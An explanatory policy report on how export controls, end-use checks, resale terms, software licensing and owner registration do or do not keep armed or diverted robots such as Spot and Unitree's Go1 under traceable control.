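Export law applies to the robot itself, so unlike makers' contracts and software licences, it binds later owners who never agreed to anything and still applies after an owner installs a different controller. However, the rules require very little of someone exporting an ordinary robot, and officials visit so few exported goods that they would probably miss diversion, where a product reaches a user, place or purpose other than the one declared at sale.

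### How the rules follow the goods

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers everything inside the country and American-made goods anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of their value, or more than a tenth for destinations such as Iran.

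The regulations distinguish three kinds of movement. An export takes goods out of the United States, a re-export takes them from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes their user or purpose within a foreign country. Suppose an American maker sells a robot to a warehouse company in Germany, which sells it to a dealer in Dubai, who sells it to a buyer in Iran. The sale to Dubai is a re-export that normally needs no licence, but the sale to Iran needs one if the robot is on the American control list. The dealer breaks American law by selling without a licence, even though he has never dealt with the maker and may not know the law applies to him.

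Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the goods are, where they are going, who will receive them and how the recipient will use them. The exporter has to answer these questions, usually without an official reviewing the answers.

### Where ordinary robots fall on the control lists

Code 2B997 on the American list of controlled products covers robots that use sensor feedback in real time to generate or modify their programs, according to the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations. It excludes robots covered by two stricter entries, 2B007 and 2B207, which are for machines built to handle explosives, withstand heavy radiation or work at very high altitudes.

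BIS controls 2B997 robots, and software specially designed for them, only for "anti-terrorism" reasons. These controls restrict trade with a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, so an American company can ship such a robot to most of the world without a licence unless the buyer or the intended use triggers another rule.

Some legged robots may not fit even this entry, because the regulations define a robot as a "manipulation mechanism" that can position or orient materials, parts, tools or special devices. A humanoid that uses its cameras to guide its hands fits this definition well. A four-legged robot without an arm does not obviously fit, and its maker might classify it as EAR99, the category for goods that the regulations cover but the list does not. The classification matters when people outside the United States resell robots to Iran, because they need American permission for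 more kinds of listed goods than of EAR99 goods. It matters little for Russia, because since 2023 American rules have required a licence for nearly all machinery going there, and BIS normally refuses one.

The European Union and China also leave ordinary robots off their main lists.

| | Robots under strict control | Ordinary legged and humanoid robots | Main rule for unlisted goods and military use |
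|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Built for explosives, heavy radiation or very high altitude | 2B997 or EAR99 | Covers military users in certain countries, but only for a separate list of goods |
| European Union | Much the same, under shared international agreements | Not listed | Covers certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo |
| China | Built for explosives or heavy radiation | Not on the combined list that took effect in December 2024 | Covers threats to national security, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism |

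An American-made robot with a gun mounted on it would probably be classified as a military item, and exporting it would require State Department permission. But a buyer can import the unarmed robot without a licence and attach the gun afterwards.

### Military buyers and unlisted goods

Export rules also restrict some sales because of the buyer. The American military end-use rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that certain goods are going to a military user, or for a military purpose, in countries including China. In 2020 BIS added military users in China to the rule, which already covered military uses there (*Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use*, Federal Register, 2020). Military users include national police and intelligence organisations as well as the armed forces.

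The rule for China applies only to a separate list of goods, and 2B997 robots are not on it. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, a republished copy of the list, includes changes that BIS made on 14 August 2026. The list covers some drones, computers, cameras and electronic parts, but has no general entry for robots. An American company might therefore need a licence to sell a Chinese army unit a spare camera but not to sell it a robot dog. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744* shows that the same limit applies to sales to companies that BIS has publicly named as military users.

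Other rules still cover some of these sales. Exporters need a licence for any goods under the regulations, including EAR99 goods, if they know the goods are for military intelligence in certain countries. BIS can also tell an individual exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. Its Entity List names organisations that generally cannot receive even ordinary American goods without a licence. For cheap robots, lists of people and organisations are therefore more useful than lists of products, but anyone can set up a new company that isn't listed yet. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, then postponed it for a year, until November 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *2025 Year in Review*.

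Under the American rules, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness of a high probability that it is true, so deliberately avoiding finding out does not excuse an exporter. But a maker that sells through a web shop or a dealer may know nothing suspicious about the final buyer.

The EU's rule on military use is narrower in a different way, as it covers building goods into military items, and using equipment to develop, produce or maintain such items, in a country under an arms embargo. Adding a gun to a robot to make a weapon would probably qualify, but an army's use of an unmodified robot to carry supplies might not.

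China's 2020 Export Control Law requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or should know, that they could endanger national security or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. In 2023 China went further with drones, banning exports of unlisted civilian models that the exporter knows are for military purposes, but that rule does not cover walking robots.

### End-user statements and the "no re-export to Russia" clause

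Governments often ask the buyer for an end-user statement, which names who will use the goods and for what, and usually includes a promise not to pass them on without permission. American exporters applying for a licence to send listed goods worth more than $50,000 to China must obtain this statement from China's commerce ministry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *China Export Control Information*. An exporter who needs no licence does not need the statement, so a typical robot sale would not involve one.

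Robot parts can face stricter requirements than the finished machine. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of certain rare-earth magnets, which robot makers use in motors. That month, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that China wanted assurances that the magnets Tesla needed for its Optimus humanoid would not be used for military purposes.

Since March 2024, the EU has required companies that sell certain goods to buyers outside the EU and a group of partner countries to prohibit, in the sales contract, re-export to Russia or for use there. The requirement is in Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on trade sanctions against Russia. The contract must also provide adequate remedies for a breach, such as ending the contract or charging a penalty. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority.

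The clause covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and a list of "common high priority" items that Russia seeks for its weapons. The EU, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom developed the list together, and it grew from 38 items in July 2023 to 50 by February 2024. It includes processors, cameras and bearings, but not complete robots. A European robot maker therefore has to include the clause when it sells spare processors to a dealer in Kazakhstan, but generally not when it sells the dealer a whole robot. It can add the clause voluntarily at little cost.

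Like Boston Dynamics' weapon ban, the clause binds only the buyer who signs it. To compensate, the European Commission's suggested wording requires the buyer to use its best efforts to keep later resellers from defeating the clause's purpose, and to set up a way to detect such resales. A large distributor could do this, but a small shop that sells a robot for cash has no practical way to comply.

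### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that an exported item is where, and used as, the exporter said. BIS makes a few before it grants a licence and many more after the goods have arrived, which it calls post-shipment verifications. It can check goods that needed no licence, so ordinary robots are eligible. The Commerce Department's internal watchdog describes five steps in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus:

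1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes which ones to check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officials who will make the visit arrange a date.
3. An export control officer stationed abroad, or a team of agents from the United States, visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
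4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating within five days, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist adds the companies involved to a watch list and, depending on the rating, opens an investigative lead or nominates them for the public Unverified List.

The supervisor chooses one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the user is complying with the rules. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate, the officer could not find it, or nobody could establish what had happened to the goods. Before shipping to a company on the Unverified List, an exporter needs a signed statement from that company, even if the goods require no licence.

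Advance notice of a check is a particular problem for robots because it gives the owner time to prepare. An owner who has bolted a gun to a robot dog can remove it in a few minutes, whereas a large machine tool diverted to a weapons factory would be hard to move back for a visit. An officer can confirm the robot's serial number and location, but will learn about its use mainly from the owner's explanations and whatever records the robot kept. A check is therefore better at catching a robot that has gone to the wrong country or company than one that its declared owner misuses.

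Visits can also come too late. The auditors found that one specialist searched for transactions 12 months old, while another looked at transactions up to five years old. A robot could be resold several times in five years, and many cheap robots would have broken down.

### What the auditors found

BIS has checked very few exports to China and Hong Kong. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which focused on those two destinations, BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports for post-shipment verification in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,300. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, it selected 642 of more than 9.3 million.

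Of the 642 selected checks, 99 were still open in the bureau's case system when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but nobody had rated the results and submitted them for closure. Half of the 76 cases had been open for more than a year. In 13 of them, the specialists had failed to put Chinese companies with bad results on the watch list, so the companies could have escaped extra scrutiny when they next ordered American goods.

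The case system doesn't alert officials to overdue checks, so they have to look through the records one by one. BIS management learned of the problem only from the audit.

The earlier audit found 676 checks from the fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS had recorded as mainly related to Russia or Belarus. The auditors examined 157 of them, including every one that BIS had not rated favourable. BIS refuses licences for high-risk goods to those countries, so its specialists looked for goods that might reach them through somewhere else. The ratings for all 676 checks were:

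| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 13.9% |

BIS defended the programme by noting that almost 20 per cent of these checks were not favourable. This figure combines unfavourable and unverified ratings, and in most of these cases officers could not reach a conclusion. An unverified result can be useful, since an honest company rarely disappears. In one case, the intended recipient of goods in Hong Kong did not answer the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but the specialist never nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

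Follow-up was poor in other cases too. Specialists had not added the parties in 15 of the 94 unverified cases to the watch list, and they added 19 others only after the auditors asked about them. The longest delay was 706 days. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had not led to an investigative lead. Investigations generally take four to five years to finish, and a robot could change hands many times before anyone is punished.

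BIS objected to the finding that its enforcement for China was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one of its tools. It also argued that comparing checks with all exports is misleading, since most American exports fall outside its authority or present little risk. This is a fair objection, and the share of risky goods that officers check must be higher than 0.0097 per cent. But BIS rejected the auditors' recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that priorities change and that a fixed number might encourage officers to rush. Without such an assessment, it is difficult to judge whether BIS checks enough shipments. The bureau accepted both recommendations in the China audit, including regular monitoring of open checks.

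### Half a check for 5,000 robots

Suppose an American company ships 5,000 robots to China, each as a separate export. At the 2024 rate, the expected number of post-shipment verifications is:

5,000 × 174 ÷ 1,786,369 ≈ 0.49

That is an expected total of about 0.5 visits for all 5,000 robots. If BIS chose exports at random, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that officers visited none of the robots. If the company packed the robots in groups of 50 and declared each group as one export, the expected number of visits would fall to about 0.01.

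BIS does not choose which exports to check at random, and robots might attract more attention than the average export because China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users includes robotics. Suppose specialists picked robots 100 times as often as other goods. Officers would then visit about 49 of the 5,000, or roughly one in 100. If buyers had diverted 50 of the robots and specialists could not tell which, officers would visit an average of about 0.5 diverted robots. Robots could also receive less attention than average, because the anti-terrorism control on 2B997 marks them as relatively harmless.

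More checks would help, but BIS does so few that even a large increase would leave most robots unchecked. Good information about a suspicious buyer would help more. If a maker noticed one of its robots connecting from an unexpected country, it could report the serial number, and BIS could check that robot instead of hoping to select it from millions of records.

### Why the failure rate of checks is not a diversion rate

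The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for commercial exports of military equipment. In the 2025 fiscal year, it started checks on more than 390 export authorisations or applications and closed more than 350 cases, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials rated 27 per cent of the closed cases unfavourable. The year before, more than a third were unfavourable, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

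Officials choose cases that look suspicious, partly by comparing names with a watch list of about 295,000 entries, so the 27 per cent figure does not show what share of American military exports buyers diverted. "Unfavourable" also covers more than diversion. The most common reason in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 findings. Others included unreliable foreign parties and poor storage.

The percentage of checks that find a diversion is a poor guide to the rate across all exports. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 exports look suspicious and that buyers have diverted 75 of those 300. Officials check 100 of the suspicious exports and find about 25 diversions. If buyers diverted 0.5 per cent of the other 9,700 exports, the overall rate would be about 1.2 per cent. If they diverted 5 per cent, it would be 5.6 per cent. Officials would get the same result either way, because they checked only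 suspicious exports.

Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret, because some regions have few cases and officials may have changed how they chose which cases to check. Blue Lantern's unfavourable rate in Europe fell from 41.4 per cent to 22 per cent in a single year, while in South and Central Asia it rose from 16.7 per cent to 50 per cent.

BIS could estimate a diversion rate if it set aside some checks for randomly chosen exports. If officers visited 300 randomly selected robots and found every one with its declared user, they could be about 95 per cent confident that buyers had diverted fewer than 1 per cent. Those visits would equal about a sixth of the post-shipment verifications BIS made in the 2025 fiscal year, but officers would spend most of that time visiting honest owners.

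### Weapons with serial numbers

The Pentagon uses a more thorough method for weapons that the American government itself transfers to other governments. Under its Golden Sentry programme, staff at American embassies monitor how the recipients store and use them. For sensitive items such as night vision devices and portable missiles, officials compare serial numbers with an inventory, normally every year. They can put seals on containers so they do not have to open every one on each visit.

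This works because the recipient is a government that has agreed to inspections, keeps the weapons in known places and wants to receive more. It is still imperfect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign governments in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, but GAO found that the department could not show it had assessed most of the known incidents against the legal reporting criteria. War also makes inventories harder. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for 59 per cent, by value, of the sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine.

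A robot maker could copy parts of this system for a few large customers. A police force with 20 robots could agree to an annual inventory, which the maker could carry out over the network by having each robot send its serial number. Doing the same for thousands of private owners would be expensive and intrusive, and many of them would have no reason to agree.

### Firearms sold through resellers

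Commercial firearms are a closer comparison because many of them go to shops and distributors. In March 2020 the American government moved control over exports of most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) compared the three fiscal years before the change with three years after it:

| Recipients | 2017–2019 | 2021–2023 | Change |
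|---|---|---|---|
| All | $960 million | $1,032 million | +7% |
| Resellers | $590 million | $705 million | +20% |
| Government entities | $202 million | $159 million | −21% |
| Direct consumers | $84 million | $96 million | +14% |

Sales to resellers in countries that the government considered at high risk of diversion or misuse rose by 72 per cent. This does not prove that the move to Commerce caused the growth, since the war in Ukraine increased demand and Brazil relaxed its gun laws in 2019 before tightening them again in 2023. The comparison does show that a growing share of exports went to resellers.

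In 2023 an assassin killed a presidential candidate in Ecuador with an American gun that had been legally exported to Peru. Licensing did not prevent this, even though firearms are easier to control than robots. A firearm's purpose is obvious, and exporting one normally requires a licence.

The GAO also found gaps in staffing for the checks. BIS had 11 export control officer positions abroad in October 2024, and 26 of the 36 high-risk countries were outside their areas. Agents travelling from the United States did some of the checks, but they usually went between May and September and knew less about local business. BIS also sometimes asked Commerce staff whose main job is promoting American exports to do checks. These staff might introduce an American company to a distributor and later have to inspect it, which could lose the company a customer.

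In 2024 Commerce responded to the diversion problem by adopting a presumption that it would refuse licences for non-government buyers in the 36 countries. It also cut the normal life of a firearms licence from four years to one. The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the 2024 rule in September 2025, arguing in its *Annual Report to Congress* that the rule had given up foreign markets without any benefit to national security. A government could face the same choice over robots, since a rule strict enough to stop risky resellers also stops honest ones and helps foreign competitors.

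### More officers

BIS has since become more active, completing 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 54 before licensing and 1,786 after shipment. Officers stationed abroad made about 88 per cent of them. If there were still 11 such officers, each averaged nearly 150 checks that year, or about three a week, on top of other duties.

The bureau describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026, and the auditors noted that Congress had provided money specifically to hire more export control officers. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains that Congress also amended the law in 2025 to require annual reports to its committees, including information on end-use checks. These reports should help show whether the new staff lead to more checks or better follow-up. Tripling the 2024 rate of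 checks for China would still mean only about 1.5 visits for the 5,000 robots in the example.

### Goods that report their own location

Some American politicians want exported goods to have built-in features that help with these checks, starting with the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such chips to include location verification and make exporters report suspected diversion. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, was developing optional software that could help customers verify where their chips were. At the end of 2025, American law did not yet require any chip to report its location.

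The scale of alleged smuggling explains the interest. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in South-East Asia, according to the bureau's annual report.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Frankfurt received an answer after 12 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 1,200 kilometres away. That would rule out Moscow but not the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Relaying the message through another computer would only make the chip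 seem further away.

Robots would be harder to locate by network delay than AI chips. A chip usually sits in a data centre with a fast connection, while a robot moves around and may use a mobile network that adds tens of milliseconds. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, a robot could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that covers all of Europe and much of western Russia. Robots with satellite positioning could report a more exact location, but an owner might feed them false signals. An owner could avoid both methods by keeping the robot offline, unless it needed an expiring permission that the maker renewed only after a location report.

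A location system could also make foreign buyers suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Buyers of American robots could raise the same objection. American agencies have a similar worry about remote access to Chinese robots.

Export law gives a maker a good reason to act when it learns where a diverted robot is. American rules prohibit companies from servicing goods that they know were exported illegally. If a Spot turned up in Russia without a licence, Boston Dynamics could not lawfully repair it or send parts for it. New software would also count as an export and need its own licence. Unlike the company's weapon ban, this prohibition applies even if the current owner never accepted any terms. But export regulations generally do not cover freely published open-source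 controllers, so the owner could install one without breaking them.

### Sales that export officials never see

Export licensing applies only when goods cross a border. Reselling a robot within Ohio or mounting a gun on it there is not an export, so no end-user statement exists and no export officer has the task of visiting the owner. Export checks did not cover MSCHF's paintball-armed Spot, because an American company had sold it to an American buyer. The FCC's listing of foreign-made robots in July 2026 also applies at the border, but it restricts imports.

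American officials would also normally have no record of a robot that a Chinese company ships directly to another foreign country, such as the Unitree Go1 that someone had armed by 2022. Chinese export authorities could act, but China's control list does not cover ordinary robots.

Some real exports also leave little trace. American exporters generally do not have to file an electronic declaration for goods worth $2,500 or less that need no licence, though there are exceptions, including listed goods going to China. A private owner who sells a used EAR99 robot for $2,000 to a buyer in Serbia would usually leave only a postal customs form, so the sale would not appear in the export records that specialists search for suspicious shipments.

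## Resale limits and tracing later owners

In August 2022 an engineering company showed a four-legged robot with a rocket launcher on its back at Army-2022, an arms fair sponsored by the Russian defence ministry. The company called it the M-81 and had covered it in a black suit, but people on social media noticed that it closely resembled Unitree's Go1. *Who Let the Dogs Out*, published by the military weapons website The Armourer's Bench, also identifies it as a Go1. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022), Unitree's co-founder Chen Li said that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not know of any military use. Unitree could not trace the robot's origin and blamed resellers.

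The price may help to explain how the robot got there. A Go1 started at $2,700, while Packet Storm's *Russian military uses Chinese drones and bots in combat, over manufacturers' protests* (2022) gives the price of an M-81 as 1 million roubles, then about $16,500. The conversion work accounts for some of the difference, but a buyer with that budget could pay several middlemen and still afford the robot. Unitree had the policy and, because Russian state media had published the video, evidence of misuse, but it had no record linking the machine to the people who had sold it.

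### Diversion and state purchase

Armed Unitree robots have appeared in Chinese military footage. In May 2024 the state broadcaster showed the company's B1 robots in a joint exercise with Cambodia, and The Wire China describes one firing a mounted rifle. According to Kharon, a sanctions and security research company, the Chinese military released a video in April 2025 of a robot dog with a visible Go2 logo shooting at a target. That July a vocational college in Chongqing held a training exercise with two Unitree robot dogs, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher.

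According to Sun's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*, Unitree replied in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. The reply does not say who sold the robots to those third parties or what the sellers were told. Sun accepts the company's account and argues that the Communist Party brought the military to Unitree without needing the company's consent. Unitree may be unable to say more. Kharon quotes RAND researcher Austin Wang as saying that Chinese rules introduced in 2025 would make it illegal for the company to disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots.

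An army that buys a robot openly has not diverted it, though the purchase may still conflict with the maker's pledge.

| Military user | How the robots got there | Diversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian exhibitor, 2022 | Unknown, though Unitree blamed resellers | Probably, if the robot came from a civilian sale |
| Ukraine's 28th Mechanised Brigade, 2024 | From BRIT Alliance, a British security company | Depends on what BRIT Alliance told its supplier |
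| Chinese army, 2024 and 2025 | Unclear | Impossible to tell |
| North University of China, 2022 | Bought for "weapon science and technology" | No, because the university recorded that purpose |
| US Army, since 2023 | From American distributors | No, because the army bought them openly |

Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence work. A resale limit would not stop such a university from buying a robot for weapons research and keeping it. An army with its own suppliers also doesn't need used robots. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that a state-linked Chinese firm unveiled a robot dog built for export and armed with four anti-tank missiles at a Riyadh arms fair.

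The US Army has set aside more than $60,000 for four Unitree robots since 2023. Unitree told The Wire China that it has no business with military-affiliated parties, which can be true because the army's contracts are with distributors. A maker that wants its policy to cover such sales has to impose it on the distributors too.

### Patents and the first sale

A contract doesn't bind later owners, so makers of other products have tried to control resale through patents, which apply even to people who never signed a contract. The US Supreme Court ruled out this approach in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017).

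Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount of about 20 per cent to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges from those customers, refilled them and resold them. Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost. The court held that a patent holder's rights in an item end when it sells the item, a rule called exhaustion, and that a contract restriction cannot preserve them. Lexmark might still be able to enforce the promise under contract law, but only against the customer who made it. The same rule covered cartridges Lexmark had first sold abroad.

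A robot maker therefore cannot use its patents against someone who buys a used robot, regardless of what the first buyer promised or what the new owner attaches to it. It can still use them to stop others from manufacturing copies.

A contract claim against the first buyer can work when the item is valuable and the buyer is easy to find. In 2017 Ford sued the wrestler John Cena for selling a Ford GT sports car soon after delivery, although he had agreed to keep it for two years. They settled the following year. Few robot resales would justify a lawsuit. The maker's loss would again be hard to prove, unless the contract set a fixed sum for an unauthorised resale and a court accepted that sum as reasonable. The maker could also try suing the new owner for inducing the breach, but it would have to prove that the new owner knew about the promise, and someone who answered a classified advertisement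 probably did not.

### Who owns the copy of the software

Copyright has its own exhaustion rule. In American law, the owner of a lawful copy may sell it without the copyright holder's permission, which is why second-hand bookshops are legal. Software companies avoid the rule by licensing their programs, so the customer never owns a copy.

The Ninth Circuit accepted this approach in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010). Timothy Vernor had bought used copies of AutoCAD, a design program, from an architecture firm and offered them on eBay. The court held that a customer is a licensee, not an owner, if the copyright holder calls the transaction a licence, significantly restricts transfer, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Autodesk's terms did all of this. The firm had therefore never owned its copies, so it could not pass ownership to Vernor, and he could not pass it to his customers. They would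 have infringed copyright by installing the program. Three months later, the same court applied this test to the players of World of Warcraft.

Other American courts have put less weight on the wording. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, treated a company as the owner of its copies of some custom software because it had paid a substantial amount for them and could keep and use them indefinitely.

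The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite result from *Vernor* in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012). UsedSoft traded in second-hand licences for Oracle's database software, which customers downloaded under terms that forbade transfer. The court held that granting a permanent right to use a copy for a one-off fee is a sale, whatever the contract calls it. The sale exhausted Oracle's right to control distribution of that copy, so Oracle could not rely on the ban on transfer. The second-hand buyer counted as a lawful acquirer and could run the program. The original customer had to make its own copy unusable when it resold the licence, and could not split up a licence for many users and sell the surplus.

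### Selling a used Spot

The owner of a Spot can generally sell its body but not transfer the software licence, and Boston Dynamics's terms meet all the *Vernor* criteria. In an American court that followed *Vernor*, a second-hand buyer would infringe copyright just by switching on the robot.

A robot that nobody may lawfully run is worth little, so a careful buyer would ask Boston Dynamics for a new licence before paying. The company can then ask who the buyer is, what the robot is for and whether the buyer accepts the weapon ban. The transfer clause therefore controls resale more than any clause about resale, although it has no effect on buyers who don't know or care about it.

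The company's terms define "Product" to include software as well as robots, and they refer to customers who resell "Product". A second-hand buyer could therefore argue that permission to sell the product includes permission to transfer the software the robot needs to walk. The specific ban on transferring software would probably prevail, but courts often interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it.

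In the EU, the result would depend on how the customer paid. If the sales order grants a one-year licence that the customer must pay to renew, *UsedSoft* probably doesn't apply, because the right to use the software was never permanent. If the customer paid once for a robot whose basic software has no end date, the next owner has a good claim to run it without Boston Dynamics' permission. That owner would have no contract with the company and so would not be bound by its weapon ban. The company could still argue that EU law lets a lawful acquirer use a program only in line with its intended purpose, and that carrying a gun is not Spot's purpose. The owner would reply that the program's purpose is to make the robot walk. No EU court has decided this question for a robot.

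The only express limit on reselling Spot applies to universities and other customers who receive an academic discount. They may resell the robot to a non-academic institution only if they repay the discount or two years have passed since delivery. The clause protects Boston Dynamics' prices by stopping a university from buying at a discount and selling to a company at a profit. It does little to prevent misuse, because a buyer who waits two years can sell to anyone, and the clause does not restrict sales to other academic institutions, which could include one that does weapons research.

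Under the terms, a customer who resells a Spot for "ultra-hazardous uses" does so at its own risk and must cover the company's resulting losses. No clause requires customers to tell the next owner about the weapon ban or to tell the company who the next owner is.

### Why terms disappear along a chain of sales

A maker could require each seller to impose the same terms, including this requirement, on the next buyer. The share of robots covered would fall with every resale, because a seller who never received the terms cannot pass them on. If 80 per cent of the sellers bound by the terms comply at each resale, the share still covered after *n* resales is 0.8ⁿ, or 51 per cent after three. To keep 90 per cent of robots covered after three resales, about 96.5 per cent of those sellers would have to comply each time.

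It is better for every new owner to deal directly with the maker, because an owner who fails to register leaves a gap but doesn't stop the next owner from registering.

| Number of resales | Covered if 80% of sellers pass on the terms | Covered if 80% of owners register with the maker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% |

Both columns make the maker's position look stronger than it is. Someone who plans to arm a robot is more likely than other buyers to choose a seller who asks no questions, so misuse will be more common among the uncovered robots. Even when a seller passes the terms on, the maker may find them hard to enforce, because the contract is between the seller and the buyer and would have to state that the maker can enforce it too.

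### Leases, buy-backs, dealers and registration

Makers have several ways to keep some hold on a robot without relying on each owner to pass on the terms.

| Method | What it gives the maker | How someone escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing | Ownership, and so a right to reclaim the robot from anyone | Hiding the robot or never returning it |
| Approval or buy-back right | A chance to refuse the next owner, or to take the robot back | Selling without asking |
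| Dealer duties | The first user's name, and a threat that dealers take seriously | Reselling privately after the dealer's sale |
| Service for registered owners only | Each new owner's name and agreement | Doing without the maker's service, or replacing the controller |
| Public register | A record that police can search | Not registering, or removing the number |

Leasing gives the maker the firmest control because exhaustion applies only when an item is sold. If a customer sells a leased robot, the rent stops or the robot is not returned, so the maker learns that something is wrong even if no video appears. A robot that was sold outright can be resold repeatedly without the maker getting any such warning.

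The arrangement has to be a real lease. American commercial law treats a "lease" as a sale on credit if the customer cannot end it early and can buy the goods at the end for a token sum. The customer would then own the robot, and the maker would have only a lender's claim. Leasing also ties up the maker's money and requires staff to collect, inspect and repair returned machines. That may be worthwhile for a $75,000 robot, but for a $2,700 one, a round trip by courier and an inspection could cost a large part of the price, and few private buyers want to rent something they could own.

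A buy-back right suits a sale better. The owner promises to offer the robot to the maker first, and the maker either buys it or approves the new owner. The promise binds only the first buyer, so the maker does best to pay as much as a used-robot dealer would. Owners then have no financial reason to sell elsewhere, and the maker can wipe the robot, update it and sell it to a buyer it has checked.

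Dealers are easier to control than owners because they have a contract with the maker and want further stock. In April 2022, as Packet Storm recounts, DJI promised to stop doing business with any distributor or reseller that sold its products to customers for military purposes. A maker can carry out this threat only if it can tell which dealer sold a given machine, so it should record the serial numbers it ships to each dealer. If Unitree had kept that record, a legible serial number on the M-81 would have led to a dealer, and the dealer's invoices would have led to a customer.

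Dealers could also check customers better than a factory can. RobotLab, a Texas company that imports Unitree robots, already tests each machine before resale and deals with the buyer. Its chief executive told The Wire China that most customers buy Unitree robots for research because "there is no set use case". That makes screening difficult, since an honest buyer may have no definite plan to describe. Unitree also sells through Amazon, where nobody asks buyers about their plans. In the EU, makers can require authorised dealers to sell only to end users and to one another, which keeps the robots out of unauthorised shops but does not restrict private resale.

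The most direct way to handle private resale is to register each new owner. The seller releases the robot from their account and the buyer claims it. Apple's Activation Lock works much like this, making a used iPhone unusable until its previous owner removes it from their account. A robot's maker could withhold only updates, repairs and warranty cover from unregistered owners, or it could refuse to let the robot start. Blocking startup would force nearly every owner who keeps the maker's controller to register, but it would also leave honest buyers with an unusable robot if the seller has died, gone bankrupt or forgotten a password. Phone recyclers complain that they have to scrap working phones that are still locked to a previous owner's account.

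### What drone and gun records can trace

A state can require every owner to register, including those who never deal with the maker. American experience with registering drones and firearms gives some idea of how well this would work for robots.

The FAA has required most drone owners to register since December 2015. Recreational pilots pay $5 and put a single number on all their drones, so the number identifies the owner, and anyone who acquires a drone must mark it with their own number. In 2024 the register held roughly 800,000 drones. Nobody has an exact count of the drones in use, so the compliance rate can't be calculated from that figure alone.

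A number on a drone's label is hard to read during flight, so the FAA added Remote ID. The drone broadcasts its serial number or a temporary identifier, its position and its operator's position over a short-range radio signal that a phone can receive. Only the authorities can match the number to a name. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because add-on transmitters for older drones were hard to get. GAO found in June 2024 that police forces knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them direct access to owners' details.

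A similar broadcast from robots would work offline, unlike network-based methods. A police officer facing an armed robot dog could read its number from across the street. The owner could disconnect the transmitter or install a controller that leaves it off, but the missing signal would show that something was wrong. The broadcast would not help identify a robot in a video, because video doesn't record radio signals. It would also reveal the operator's location to anyone nearby, a complaint that drone pilots made in a lawsuit against Remote ID. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2022.

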